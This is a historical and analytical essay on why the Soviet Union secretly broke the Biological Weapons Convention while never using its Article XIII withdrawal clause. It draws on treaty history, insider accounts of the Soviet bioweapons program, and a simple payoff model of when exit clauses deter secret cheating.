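# Why the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention instead of withdrawing, and what this says about exit clauses

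## The Biological Weapons Convention, its withdrawal clause and the Soviet program

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the international treaty that outlaws germ weapons, opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on April 10, 1972 and entered into force on March 26, 1975. The Soviet Union helped write it, signed it on the first day and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that receive and keep the treaty's official papers. The Soviet Union also secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history from the day the treaty took effect until the country collapsed in December 1991.

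The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention lawfully. Article XIII, the withdrawal clause, lets a party leave with only three months' notice. The Soviet government never gave that notice, choosing instead to break the agreement in secret while professing to obey it. That choice bears on a common question in treaty design, because one argument for including an exit clause is that a party free to leave has less reason to cheat. Other arms treaties contain such clauses, and some AI developers have written looser versions into their published safety policies.

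### What the treaty bans

The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* gives the full text with a short negotiating history. In Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents and toxins in types and amounts that have no medical, protective or other peaceful justification. The article also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

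Under the convention, whether a country may hold a germ depends on the purpose and the quantity, not on a list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep a flask of anthrax to develop vaccines but not to make weapons, so an outsider who sees only the flask learns very little about compliance. Article II gave parties nine months from the convention's entry into force to destroy anything banned that they held or turn it to peaceful use.

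The words "never in any circumstances" also rule out retaliation. Even a party attacked with plague would have no right under the BWC to build a plague weapon of its own. Some agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a party temporarily suspend certain obligations while remaining a member. The BWC has none, so a party can lawfully return to biological weapons only by withdrawing under Article XIII.

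### How a party may leave

The second paragraph of Article XIII gives each party a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" if "it decides" that a certain condition holds. The party itself therefore judges whether the condition is met. No court reviews the decision, the other parties cannot refuse it, and the UN Security Council has no vote on it.

A state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events", related to the subject matter of the treaty, "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. Read literally, this condition is strict. A change of government or a trade dispute would not meet it, because the events must relate to biological weapons and threaten the state's most vital interests. But each state judges for itself whether it has met the condition, so the clause limits the reasons a government can give in public but hardly limits what it can do.

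A withdrawing state must notify all the other parties and the Security Council three months in advance. The notice must state the extraordinary events that the state "regards" as having endangered its supreme interests, but it need not include evidence. Under Article VI, by contrast, a state that accuses another of a breach should supply "all possible evidence", so the BWC sets a higher standard of proof for complaining than for leaving. It also attaches no penalty to withdrawal. But a state cannot leave quietly, because every other party would receive the notice and could challenge its stated reasons.

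Leaving the BWC would not release a state from its obligations under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of germ weapons in war. Article VIII of the BWC leaves those obligations untouched. The Soviet Union had joined the protocol, though with a reservation that allowed it to retaliate in kind.

Moscow could easily have written the statement that Article XIII requires for withdrawal. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that Soviet officials had been accusing the United States since 1949 of using biological weapons around the world. The accusations were fabricated, but a notice based on them would have met the article's formal requirements, so legal difficulty does not explain why the Soviet Union stayed in the treaty.

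No state appears ever to have used the withdrawal clause, and membership has only grown. Cross and Klotz count 183 members in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, and by May 2025 the total had reached 189.

### What the negotiators left out

The withdrawal clause dates from the first draft of the convention, which Britain tabled in Geneva on July 10, 1969. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a running chronology of chemical and biological arms control, reprints that draft, and its withdrawal clause is almost word for word the one in the BWC today. Other parts of the draft did not survive, including a ban on research aimed at producing biological weapons, an express ban on their use, and a provision for the UN Secretary-General to investigate, without first asking the Security Council, any complaint that a state had suffered a biological attack.

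The British draft of July 1969 provided for no routine inspections, although Leitenberg holds that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted on-site verification along with the research ban. Under the draft, a complaint about production or possession, where nobody had yet used a weapon, would have gone to the Security Council, and the Secretary-General would have investigated only at the Council's request. Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, described the changes to the draft in a written answer of November 1971, printed in Hansard (1971), the record of the British Parliament. He named the ban on use and the Secretary-General's procedure as the main differences and did not mention inspection. British officials had never thought verification possible and preferred an unverified ban to no ban. A hidden Soviet factory would have been about as safe under their draft as under the final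 treaty.

Neither superpower pushed for stricter verification. According to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), the Soviets feared that inspectors would be American spies, while the Americans worried that inspections would miss a secret Soviet program anyway. Cross and Klotz report that American officials thought Moscow unlikely to accept on-site checks, and that James Leonard, the chief US negotiator, called the result a "gentleman's agreement". France found this unacceptable. Its representative told a UN committee in November 1971 that a state "cannot merely have faith in the goodwill of other Powers" where its security is at stake, according to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*.

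That left two remedies. Under Article V, the parties consult one another about problems. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could veto such an investigation.

Two weeks after the signing ceremonies, Britain, Poland and Yugoslavia tried to strengthen Article VI by asking the Council to declare in advance that it was ready to investigate complaints. The text never came to a vote. CBW Events' *April 2022 selections* (2022), following the historian Nicholas Sims, attributes this to a threatened Chinese veto over Taiwan's signature of the treaty. Nobody lodged an Article VI complaint for forty-seven years. Russia lodged the first in October 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office,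 records that the Council did not adopt the Russian resolution. The treaty's only procedure for dealing with violators therefore went unused throughout the Soviet program.

### The Soviet program, 1928 to 1992

The program began more than forty years before the treaty. In 1928 the Revolutionary Military Council issued a secret decree ordering both offensive and defensive work, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Over the next decades Soviet scientists made weapons out of anthrax, plague, tularemia, smallpox and several other diseases, using strains found in nature. Historians call this work the first generation of the program. It had stalled by the late 1960s, and Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the program's civilian arm, claimed that the military command had considered closing it.

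The United States did end its offensive biological weapons program. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon unconditionally renounced all methods of biological warfare and confined US work to defensive research. In February 1970 the White House extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms make, and in July 1971 the Army began destroying its stocks at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

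The Soviet Union had insisted that any treaty also cover chemical weapons. On March 30, 1971, it dropped this demand and proposed a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts on August 5, and the UN General Assembly commended the treaty on December 16 by 110 votes to none.

At about the same time, the Soviet leadership approved a second-generation program, which would use genetic engineering to make strains that do not occur in nature. The exact date is unknown outside the Russian archives because Moscow has never released the papers, and the scientists who have talked were not cleared to know about decisions at that level. Leitenberg writes that the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved the expansion "precisely at the end of 1971". Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the program with Leitenberg, places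 the decision "sometime during 1969–1971" in some passages and around 1972 in others. He also mentions a top-secret edict of 1971 that ordered the creation of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that ran much of the new work under military direction, though Biopreparat was not established until 1974. The edict and Leitenberg's account both support 1971, so that is the most reasonable date to use.

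The Soviet Union signed the BWC on April 10, 1972. It ratified the treaty on March 26, 1975, the same day as Britain and the United States, and the treaty took effect immediately. That year the Soviet government stated that it possessed no biological weapons. Leitenberg dates the violation from 1975, which is legally correct because the treaty bound nobody before then. Zilinskas writes that the Soviets were already violating its most important provisions when they signed, which accurately describes the work in their laboratories at the time.

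Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the second-generation program, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, plus an open-air test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar count of five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. Biopreparat alone employed some 30,000 to 40,000 people. The General Staff's 15th Directorate ran the whole program.

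Much of this was reserve capacity. At least seven or eight plants were ready to switch to weapons production if the leadership expected a major war with the United States, and Leitenberg estimates that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of the order. By 1990 the program had proof-tested thirteen agents and the means to deliver them. But after almost two decades of genetic work, the stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains rather than engineered ones.

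In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted that the program had existed and broken the treaty, and ordered it to stop. A headline that April in the Moscow newspaper *Izvestiya*, quoted in translation in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, read in part, "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived". Russian officials have since gone back to denying the program.

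### The choices open to Moscow

In the early 1970s the Soviet leadership could have dealt with the treaty in any of five ways.

1. Stay out. France and China both did. France objected to the lack of international control, though it passed its own law against biological weapons in June 1972, and China called the treaty a "sham" and criticized it for leaving chemical weapons alone. Neither absence held anything up. A Soviet absence would have, because Article XIV made ratification by all three depositaries a condition of entry into force. With Moscow outside there would have been no BWC, at least not in that form.

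2. Sign without ratifying. The legal effect would have been the same, but slower to show. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until December 1974, so a Soviet delay would have attracted little notice for more than two years.

3. Join and comply. This meant ending the offensive program and destroying or converting the stocks by December 26, 1975. American departments and agencies certified to their president that they were in full compliance as of that date.

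4. Join and later withdraw. The arithmetic here is curious. A notice sent on the day the treaty took effect would have released the Soviet Union in late June 1975, six months before the deadline for destroying its stocks. Nor did the option lapse. The government could have sent the same notice in any year up to 1991.

5. Join and cheat.

If the Soviet leadership approved the program's expansion in 1971, it did so months before signing the convention and more than three years before ratifying it. Even if the approval came on the latest of the proposed dates, the program begun in 1928 was still running when the Soviet Union signed. The Soviet Union therefore already had the program when it took on the obligation, and it was violating the ban on the day its 1975 ratification brought the ban into force. Article XIII describes a different situation, in which a member joins in good faith and changes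 its mind after an extraordinary event.

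## What theory says about when an exit clause prevents secret cheating

The usual argument for exit clauses concerns governments that sign in good faith. A government joins a treaty without knowing how burdensome it will be ten years later. If the burden grows too great and the treaty offers no lawful way out, the government may break it. If it can leave instead, the other parties at least know that it is no longer bound.

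Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, argues that uncertainty about the future is a major source of broken agreements, so states should break agreements less often when the terms allow for uncertainty. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) finds withdrawal provisions in 70 percent of a sample of international agreements and escape clauses in 19 percent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent of the sample, have no withdrawal provision, escape clause or time limit. A time limit can serve a similar purpose, and *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats it as a form of insurance for states that might otherwise refuse to commit.

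### The case for a lawful exit

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer links exit clauses to cheating most directly. His *Exiting Treaties* (2005) describes a permissive exit clause as a safety valve for parties that would "otherwise become habitual rule violators" after circumstances change. But if leaving is too easy, states will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners will invest less in the agreement. If leaving is too hard, some states will never join, and others may break the rules when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

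Governments do use exit clauses. Helfer counts 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. But we can't infer from this how many secret breaches the withdrawals replaced, because nobody can count the breaches that stayed secret.

The fullest formal version of the argument comes from research on trade. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two countries that have agreed to keep their trade barriers low. In every period, firms in each country press their government for protection, and the strength of that pressure varies at random. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much the other faces or how much either will face later.

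The countries are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by raising its own trade barriers while the other keeps its barriers low, but both are worse off if both raise them than if neither does. Without an escape clause, the agreement is held together by the threat that each government will cooperate until it observes a defection, then punish the other forever. That threat can fail to deter a government in a year when pressure at home to raise barriers is intense enough.

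Rosendorff and Milner therefore add an escape clause, which lets a government raise its barriers for one period, pay a penalty in public, and return to the agreement with its reputation intact. The government invokes the clause when the gain from protection is larger than the penalty, and otherwise obeys the normal rules.

This works only while the penalty for using the clause stays below the level at which a government would be indifferent between accepting the penalty to stay in the agreement and abandoning the agreement for good. Above that level, no government uses the clause, and a severe enough shock destroys the agreement. If the penalty is close to zero, governments invoke the clause constantly and the agreement restrains nobody.

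The history of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, fits this account fairly well. A government that used GATT's escape clause, Article XIX, had to compensate the affected exporters or face retaliation. Governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used antidumping rules, which were less burdensome, more than two thousand times from 1970 on. They also pressed exporting countries to accept "voluntary" limits on their sales, a practice of doubtful legality under the treaty.

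The penalties for lawfully using the escape clause in trade agreements had been so heavy that governments turned to worse alternatives, such as voluntary limits on exports. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, negotiators banned those limits and suspended the right to retaliate for the first three years that a government used the clause. This is decent evidence that the penalty for using an exit affects how governments break their commitments. It is much weaker evidence about secret cheating, because everyone involved could see the alternatives, including the exporters that had agreed to ship fewer cars.

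### Breaches that everyone can see

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government cannot cheat in secret. The model leaves out the probability of detection, which amounts to setting it at 100 percent, so the other side sees and punishes every defection. The penalty for using the escape clause works because other members can see that the government has borne it, and the institution's main role is to provide that information.

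Other work on trade does include secrets. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies governments with private information about the political pressure they face. Such a government can hide its motive for raising a tariff, but it can't easily hide the tariff from the exporters who have to pay it.

Rosendorff and Milner also let a government abandon the agreement only by defecting for good, so open departure and flagrant violation are the same move. Helfer objects that scholars of international relations often call both "defection". A state that withdraws announces it in advance and breaks no rule, so the other parties cannot use the treaty's own sanctions against it. It also gives up its seat and its say in how the treaty develops, which a state that cheats in secret keeps as long as nobody catches it.

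Helfer then asks why any government would leave a treaty openly if it could cheat secretly with little risk. His answer applies to coordination problems, in which states mainly need to do the same thing, such as use the same railway gauge or the same language for air traffic control. A state that dislikes the agreed gauge gains nothing by secretly laying track of another width, but it may gain a lot by threatening to leave unless the others switch. The notice period gives everyone time to bargain.

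That answer does not carry over to weapons, where a state can profit from a secret weapon because its rivals have given theirs up. For treaties of this kind, Helfer explains how limits on exit might encourage cooperation but does not show why a state able to cheat undetected would leave instead. He also observes that where monitoring is weak, a state has little need to leave, since it can violate the treaty without getting caught. He has human rights conventions in mind, but the observation applies equally to the BWC, which has no routine inspections.

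Helfer recounts one experiment that partly supports the safety-valve idea. John Orbell and colleagues (1984) let players in a prisoner's dilemma leave the game for a fixed payment. They expected cooperators to leave, because cooperators earned less by staying, but defectors were more likely to go. The experimenters thought cooperators stayed out of an ethical or group-minded impulse. So an exit can remove players who would otherwise exploit the rest. But the experimenters had deliberately made exit attractive, and it is disputed whether exit is attractive to a state with a secret weapon.

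The trade model is also a poor match for the BWC because it deals with escape clauses, while the BWC offers only withdrawal. Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties usually lack escape clauses, citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements and the treaties on intermediate-range missiles. They attribute this to the smaller role of sudden domestic pressure in arms control, partly because the military, often the most important constituency, may take part in the negotiations. If they are right, the kind of shock that makes an escape clause useful in trade is less common in arms control.

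### Detection and its consequences

Strategists of the early Cold War approached the matter from the evader's side. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, argued that the risk of detection would not by itself deter a violator. The violator must also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Iklé examined four kinds of consequence:

- the reaction of world opinion
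- the political reaction of the injured country
- military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement
- political and military measures that go beyond restoration

The injured country has to organize and pay for the military measures itself, so a violator has some reason to hope that it will never take them. Iklé raised this problem in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, asking "After detection—what?" Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, calls this "the fundamental arms control compliance question".

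Iklé's argument implies that an exit clause has limited power to prevent cheating. The penalty a state expects for cheating depends on the chance of detection and on what happens afterward, and the clause changes neither. It only makes open withdrawal less damaging, which gives a state little reason to withdraw if it expects almost no penalty for cheating.

Treaty makers might then try to raise the chance of detection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) explains why this is hard. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Information that helps a rival check compliance may also reveal other capabilities or targets, according to a Belfer Center seminar notice, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*. Where no amount of monitoring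 satisfies both requirements, the states go on arming. Coe and Vaynman consider this tradeoff the main obstacle to arms control. Their online appendix extends the model to a case in which both sides may arm, and the main results still hold.

Rosendorff and Milner's trade model assumes that states can observe each other's behavior, while for Coe and Vaynman such observation is the hardest thing to agree on. If so, the chance of detection depends partly on the negotiations, and a state that intends to cheat will bargain to keep it low. Honest states may also resist inspection, so resistance alone doesn't show that a state intends to cheat.

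The bargain is even harder to reach in biology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit military competition without giving up the valuable civilian ones. The BWC's ban depends on purpose, so an inspector would have to enter vaccine plants and ordinary laboratories, learn a lot about legitimate work, and still judge intentions.

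### A model of the choice

The trade models leave out secrecy, and the arms control literature says little about lawful exit. A small model can put the two together. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the works above. A state that belongs to an arms treaty can comply, withdraw or cheat, and seven quantities decide which it prefers:

- **R** is the value of the rival's restraint, meaning what the state gains because others obey.
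- **S** is the value of the weapon while it remains secret.
- **O** is the value of the weapon once others know about it.
- **K** is the cost of concealment.
- **p** is the chance of exposure.
- **D** is the total loss if exposed.
- **E** is the cost of exit.

The payoffs are:

- Comply: R
- Withdraw: O − E
- Cheat: R + S − K − pD

A state that complies enjoys its rival's restraint, worth R, but has no weapon. A state that withdraws may openly build a weapon worth O, but it loses R because the rival is free to respond. A cheater keeps the rival's restraint and has a secret weapon worth S, but it must spend resources on concealment and risk exposure. D is the total loss from exposure, including the end of the rival's restraint, any fall in the weapon's value from S to O, and whatever punishment follows.

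The cost of exit, E, includes more than legal penalties, and the BWC has no legal penalties for leaving. Helfer lists other consequences of leaving a treaty, including a worse reputation, lost influence over the other members, and sanctions imposed outside the treaty. Negotiators can write a clause that allows withdrawal without legal penalty, but they have much less control over these other consequences.

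Suppose first that a state gains a lot from its rival's restraint and that its weapon would lose most of its value if others knew of it. Let R = 5, S = 6, O = 2, K = 1, p = 0.2, D = 10 and E = 3. Cheating yields 5 + 6 − 1 − 2, or 8. Complying yields 5 and withdrawing yields −1, so the state cheats.

Making exit free raises the payoff from withdrawal to 2, but the state still cheats. The other parties would have to reward withdrawal by more than 6 to make the state prefer it to cheating. Better detection would stop the cheating, because the payoff from cheating falls as p rises and drops below 5 once p passes 0.5. The state then complies rather than leaves, because the treaty is worth more to it than an open weapon.

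Suppose instead that a state gets little from the treaty and that its weapon is worth as much in the open as in secret. A state that wants a deterrent might be in this position, since a deterrent only works if the other side knows about it. Let R = 1, S = O = 6, K = 1, p = 0.5, D = 4 and E = 5. Cheating yields 1 + 6 − 1 − 2 = 4, while complying and withdrawing yield 1 each. This state also cheats, but if E were 0, withdrawing would yield 6 and it would leave the treaty. Any E below 2 would be enough to make it leave.

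| State | Comply | Withdraw at stated cost | Withdraw if exit is free | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the rival's restraint and secrecy | 5 | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| Values an open weapon more than the treaty | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Better detection would not stop the state that wants an open weapon from cheating. Even if exposure were certain, cheating would yield 2, still more than complying or leaving at the original penalty. The secret weapon is worth 5 after subtracting the burden of concealment, and exposure takes away only 4. This illustrates Iklé's point that detection fails to deter when the consequences are too mild.

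In general, a free exit beats cheating only when

K + pD > R + (S − O).

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The right side is the rival's restraint plus the extra value of secrecy, both of which a cheater would give up by going public. A state that stops cheating will leave the treaty rather than comply only if an open weapon is worth more to it than the rival's restraint (O > R). So an exit clause does the least good where the treaty restrains others most effectively, because a cheater then has strong reason to stay.

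In the model, a state that leaves forfeits its rival's restraint, but this will not always happen. Helfer distinguishes treaties whose benefits members can keep to themselves, such as free trade agreements, from treaties that produce public goods, such as a healthier ozone layer. A state that leaves an ozone treaty still benefits from everyone else's efforts. If the state that prized secrecy could keep R after withdrawing, a free exit would be worth 7 to it instead of 2, still slightly less than the 8 it gets from cheating.

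These numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate how the same exit clause can lead a state to withdraw instead of cheating in one case and make no difference in another. Which case the Soviet Union resembled depends on how much its leaders valued American restraint, how much more useful secrecy made a biological weapon, and how much harm they expected from exposure.

### Regret and insincere entry

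The literature on exit clauses is mostly about states that come to regret joining a treaty. Suppose a state joins when its rival's restraint is worth 3 and the weapon is worth only 2, whether secret or known, and that concealment and exposure reduce its payoff by as much as in the deterrent example. Complying yields 3, while cheating and staying out each yield 2, so the state joins honestly. Years later, a technical advance raises the weapon's value to 6, and the value of the rival's restraint falls to 1. The state now wishes it had never joined. It cheats if leaving carries a penalty of 5, but leaves if there is no penalty. Koremenos and Helfer have this situation in mind, and an exit clause is a sensible remedy for it.

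A free exit should not tempt a state that joins intending to cheat. Staying out would have yielded roughly O, less any political damage from refusing to sign, and joining and then leaving at once through a free exit would also yield roughly O. By choosing to join and cheat, the state has already rejected an option worth about as much as a free exit. This reasoning weakens if other countries press a state hard to sign but would hardly mind its leaving later. That combination seems unusual, since a withdrawal normally attracts more attention than a failure to join.

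Stricter exit rules don't help much here either. Helfer suggests that a tough exit clause, or a ban on exit, can discourage less serious states from joining. This should deter a government that expects to obey and worries about being stuck, but one that never meant to obey has little reason to care whether it can leave. Joining is also weak evidence of good faith. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, which analyzes the concessions states make to win a rising power's agreement, describes the related puzzle that states with poor compliance records sometimes join agreements at least as often as states with good ones.

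A state that is already cheating may also come to find withdrawal more attractive than it did at the start, because concealment has become harder or exposure more likely. But as Helfer notes, a state that withdraws remains responsible for violations it committed while it was a member. Its notice of withdrawal would also give other governments a reason to ask what it had been doing until then.

The Soviet Union already had its program when it signed, so its case looks closer to joining insincerely than to joining and later regretting it. But the timing doesn't quite prove that the same people considered the treaty and the program together and decided to deceive everyone.

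### What the model leaves out

The model describes a single choice, but members of a treaty choose repeatedly over many years. Small risks of exposure add up over that time. A secret program with a 5 percent chance of exposure each year has about a 58 percent chance of exposure over seventeen years. The benefits of the weapon accumulate too, so the longer period doesn't automatically favor compliance. Repeated choices also let governments respond to one another's conduct, which a model of a single choice can't capture. In the trade models, the prospect of future cooperation keeps governments from cheating.

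The government acts on its own estimate of each quantity in the model, and those estimates may be wrong. It may underestimate the chance of exposure or exaggerate what the weapon can do. If it believes that its rival is cheating, it would put R at zero, and one might expect it to leave a treaty that it thinks restrains nobody.

The example of the secretive state, however, suggests that even a government that has lost all faith in the treaty does better by staying in and cheating, as long as the weapon is worth much more as a secret. With R at zero, the state has less to lose from exposure, so D falls from 10 to 5. Cheating then yields 0 + 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, while a free exit still yields 2.

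The model also treats the government as one person with one set of interests. In practice, the armed forces may get the weapon while the foreign ministry faces the embarrassment of exposure. Officials who run a secret program can hide its costs and risks from colleagues who would object. Helfer notes that a breach may originate with legislators, executive officials, judges or private parties, while a formal withdrawal may involve a different set of people. A secret program can continue for years because nobody with the authority to stop it asks about it, but withdrawing from a treaty requires somebody to decide to send the notice.

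## How the decision was made, according to people who worked in the program

Former insiders credit two men with winning approval for the second-generation program. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a chemist who wanted money for Soviet biology, and Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov was an army doctor who ran the existing weapons program and needed to save it. Both died before the Soviet Union collapsed, and neither published an account of his role. The story comes from scientists who worked below them, many of whom heard it from colleagues.

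### What the witnesses could know

Leitenberg and Zilinskas spent more than a decade interviewing former weapons scientists for their 2012 history of the program. They also drew on the scientists' autobiographies and the work of Russian investigative reporters. Most of the people who talked had worked for Biopreparat. Some had defected to the West, while others stayed in Russia and told their stories after 1991.

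Zilinskas explains that Biopreparat's managers learned what they knew about decisions at the top from military scientists, while working together or in relaxed moments. At Vector, the program's main virus institute, only 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared for offensive work. The witnesses are therefore much better sources on their own laboratories than on the Kremlin. Their agreement with one another is also weaker evidence than it seems, since several of them may have heard the story from the same person.

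The officers who ran the program have said almost nothing, except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. But General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces, conceded "clear violations" of the treaty in a September 1992 interview with a Russian newspaper, quoted in *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg 1996). He said that remnants of the offensive programs had lasted until 1991, but that the country had held no stockpiles because biological weapons deteriorate in storage.

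Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, contradicts Kuntsevich's denial of stockpiling. *Biohazard*, Alibek's 1999 memoir, describes hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox stored near Moscow and other cities. The US government also concluded in January 1993 that the program had included stockpiling, so Kuntsevich's denial is hard to believe. He ran the Russian committee that was supposed to bring the country back into compliance, and a smaller violation would have been easier to explain.

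Defectors have the opposite incentive, because their welcome depends partly on how important their information seems. Alibek also described work on biological warheads for intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever possessed such a warhead.

### Ovchinnikov and the rescue of Soviet biology

The first-generation program was failing by the late 1960s, partly because Soviet biology was so weak. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, used doctored data to convince Stalin that his method of treating crops would double or triple yields. Stalin and then Khrushchev backed him, and the state suppressed the teaching of ordinary genetics until Khrushchev lost power in 1964. A few directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretenses to protect them. But Zilinskas writes that most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular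 biology in the early 1970s.

Ovchinnikov was well placed to act on this. He had joined the Communist Party at 28, which most Soviet scientists considered a waste of time but nearly every institute director had to do. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. Soon afterward he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, and he also advised the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development. A former graduate student recalled that he had impressed Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader.

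Ovchinnikov and his colleagues could see that the West was pulling ahead. Aleksandr Baev, another biologist in the Academy, remembered noticing a 1969 article in *Nature* on the isolation of a group of bacterial genes, and the news that the US Congress had granted $10 million to genetics in the 1971 budget.

According to Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected in 1989, Ovchinnikov wrote a memorandum to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. Ovchinnikov argued that new biotechnology could solve the scientific problems holding up biological weapons and that this was vital to national defense. He said the state would have to commit large resources for many years, as it had done to build the atomic bomb. Pasechnik was certain that Ovchinnikov would not have sent the memorandum without support from senior academicians, including Mstislav Keldysh, the Academy's president.

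Pasechnik never read the memorandum but heard about its contents from friends in the Academy. In some versions of the story, it had four authors, including Baev. Pasechnik also reported that Ovchinnikov had modeled the memorandum on one that a physicist sent to Stalin in 1938, urging him to acquire nuclear weapons. That date is almost certainly wrong, because nuclear fission was unknown until December 1938. The best-known Soviet appeal of this kind is a letter that the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin in 1942. The error doesn't discredit the whole account, but it is typical of a story that several people have passed on.

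Several former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons. They said he wanted political influence and money for scientists he favored, and he knew the military had the money. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would fund nobody who offered ten drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal, but he reports that nearly all the scientists interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov did more than anyone else to win political and military support.

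A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute praised him in an interview for convincing the country's leaders to take "biosecurity" seriously. The director said that three joint decrees of the party and government followed, in 1973, 1981 and 1985, and that five Academy institutes were among those chosen to carry them out. The director left out the weapons, as one would expect from an admirer inside Russia, but agreed with the defectors that Ovchinnikov persuaded the leaders.

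If the memorandum dates from 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov was promoting a technique that barely existed. Baev dated the start of the recombinant DNA era, in which scientists could join genes from different organisms, to American work of 1972 and 1973. The Soviet leadership apparently approved the program because it trusted a brilliant adviser's prediction. There was no working weapon to examine, and few people in the government knew enough biology to question him.

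### Smirnov and the General Staff

Ovchinnikov also needed a sponsor in the armed forces, and Smirnov had good reason to help. Smirnov had run the biological weapons program day to day under Stalin, who made him minister of health in 1947 and demoted him in 1952. After Stalin's death, Smirnov took over the General Staff's 7th Directorate, which managed the first-generation program. Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare".

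By the late 1960s, some of Smirnov's colleagues in the Ministry of Defense said that his program was not "solving problems" and thought that the growing Soviet nuclear arsenal made germ weapons unnecessary. President Nixon's decision to give up the American program may have helped their case, because American officials had concluded that the weapons were not militarily useful.

Genetic engineering gave Smirnov an answer to both objections. It promised better weapons, and the Americans might get them first. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told the General Staff that the United States had only pretended to end its program and had moved the work to universities and private companies. Senior officers who wanted to close the Soviet program would have had trouble disproving this. This account is plausible, but Zilinskas infers it from Smirnov's position and interests and does not quote anyone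 who heard him make the argument.

Published American articles could have helped Smirnov. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's Command and General Staff College ran a lead article titled "Ethnic Weapons", about agents that would harm only populations without a natural defense against them. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the idea had official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same was true in America.

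Zilinskas also cites a 1977 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by two retired Soviet generals. Referring to Pentagon budget documents from 1963 and 1970, they claimed that the United States had long been working on "genetic weapons", including an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague. The article appeared too late to have influenced a decision made around 1971. At most it is evidence that Soviet officers had been reading the budget documents with suspicion.

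The General Staff eventually abolished the 7th Directorate and created the 15th Directorate to run the new program, which was far larger than the old one. Smirnov, the officer who had the most to lose if the old program closed, headed the 15th Directorate until he retired in 1985.

### Brezhnev's delegation of military matters

The Politburo could have overruled the generals but seldom tried. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, told the American researcher John Hines in the early 1990s that Brezhnev was "very weak" in military decision-making. Danilevich said that Brezhnev would tremble during exercises when he had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brezhnev disliked thinking about such questions, he said, and left the minister of defense free to decide what forces the country needed.

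Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at a Soviet research institute, gave a similar account. He said that the Politburo left weapons purchases to the Ministry of Defense, and that the General Staff defined the threats those weapons were supposed to meet. Officers who wanted a new weapon could therefore describe the danger that justified it, and hardly anyone outside the military could check their claims.

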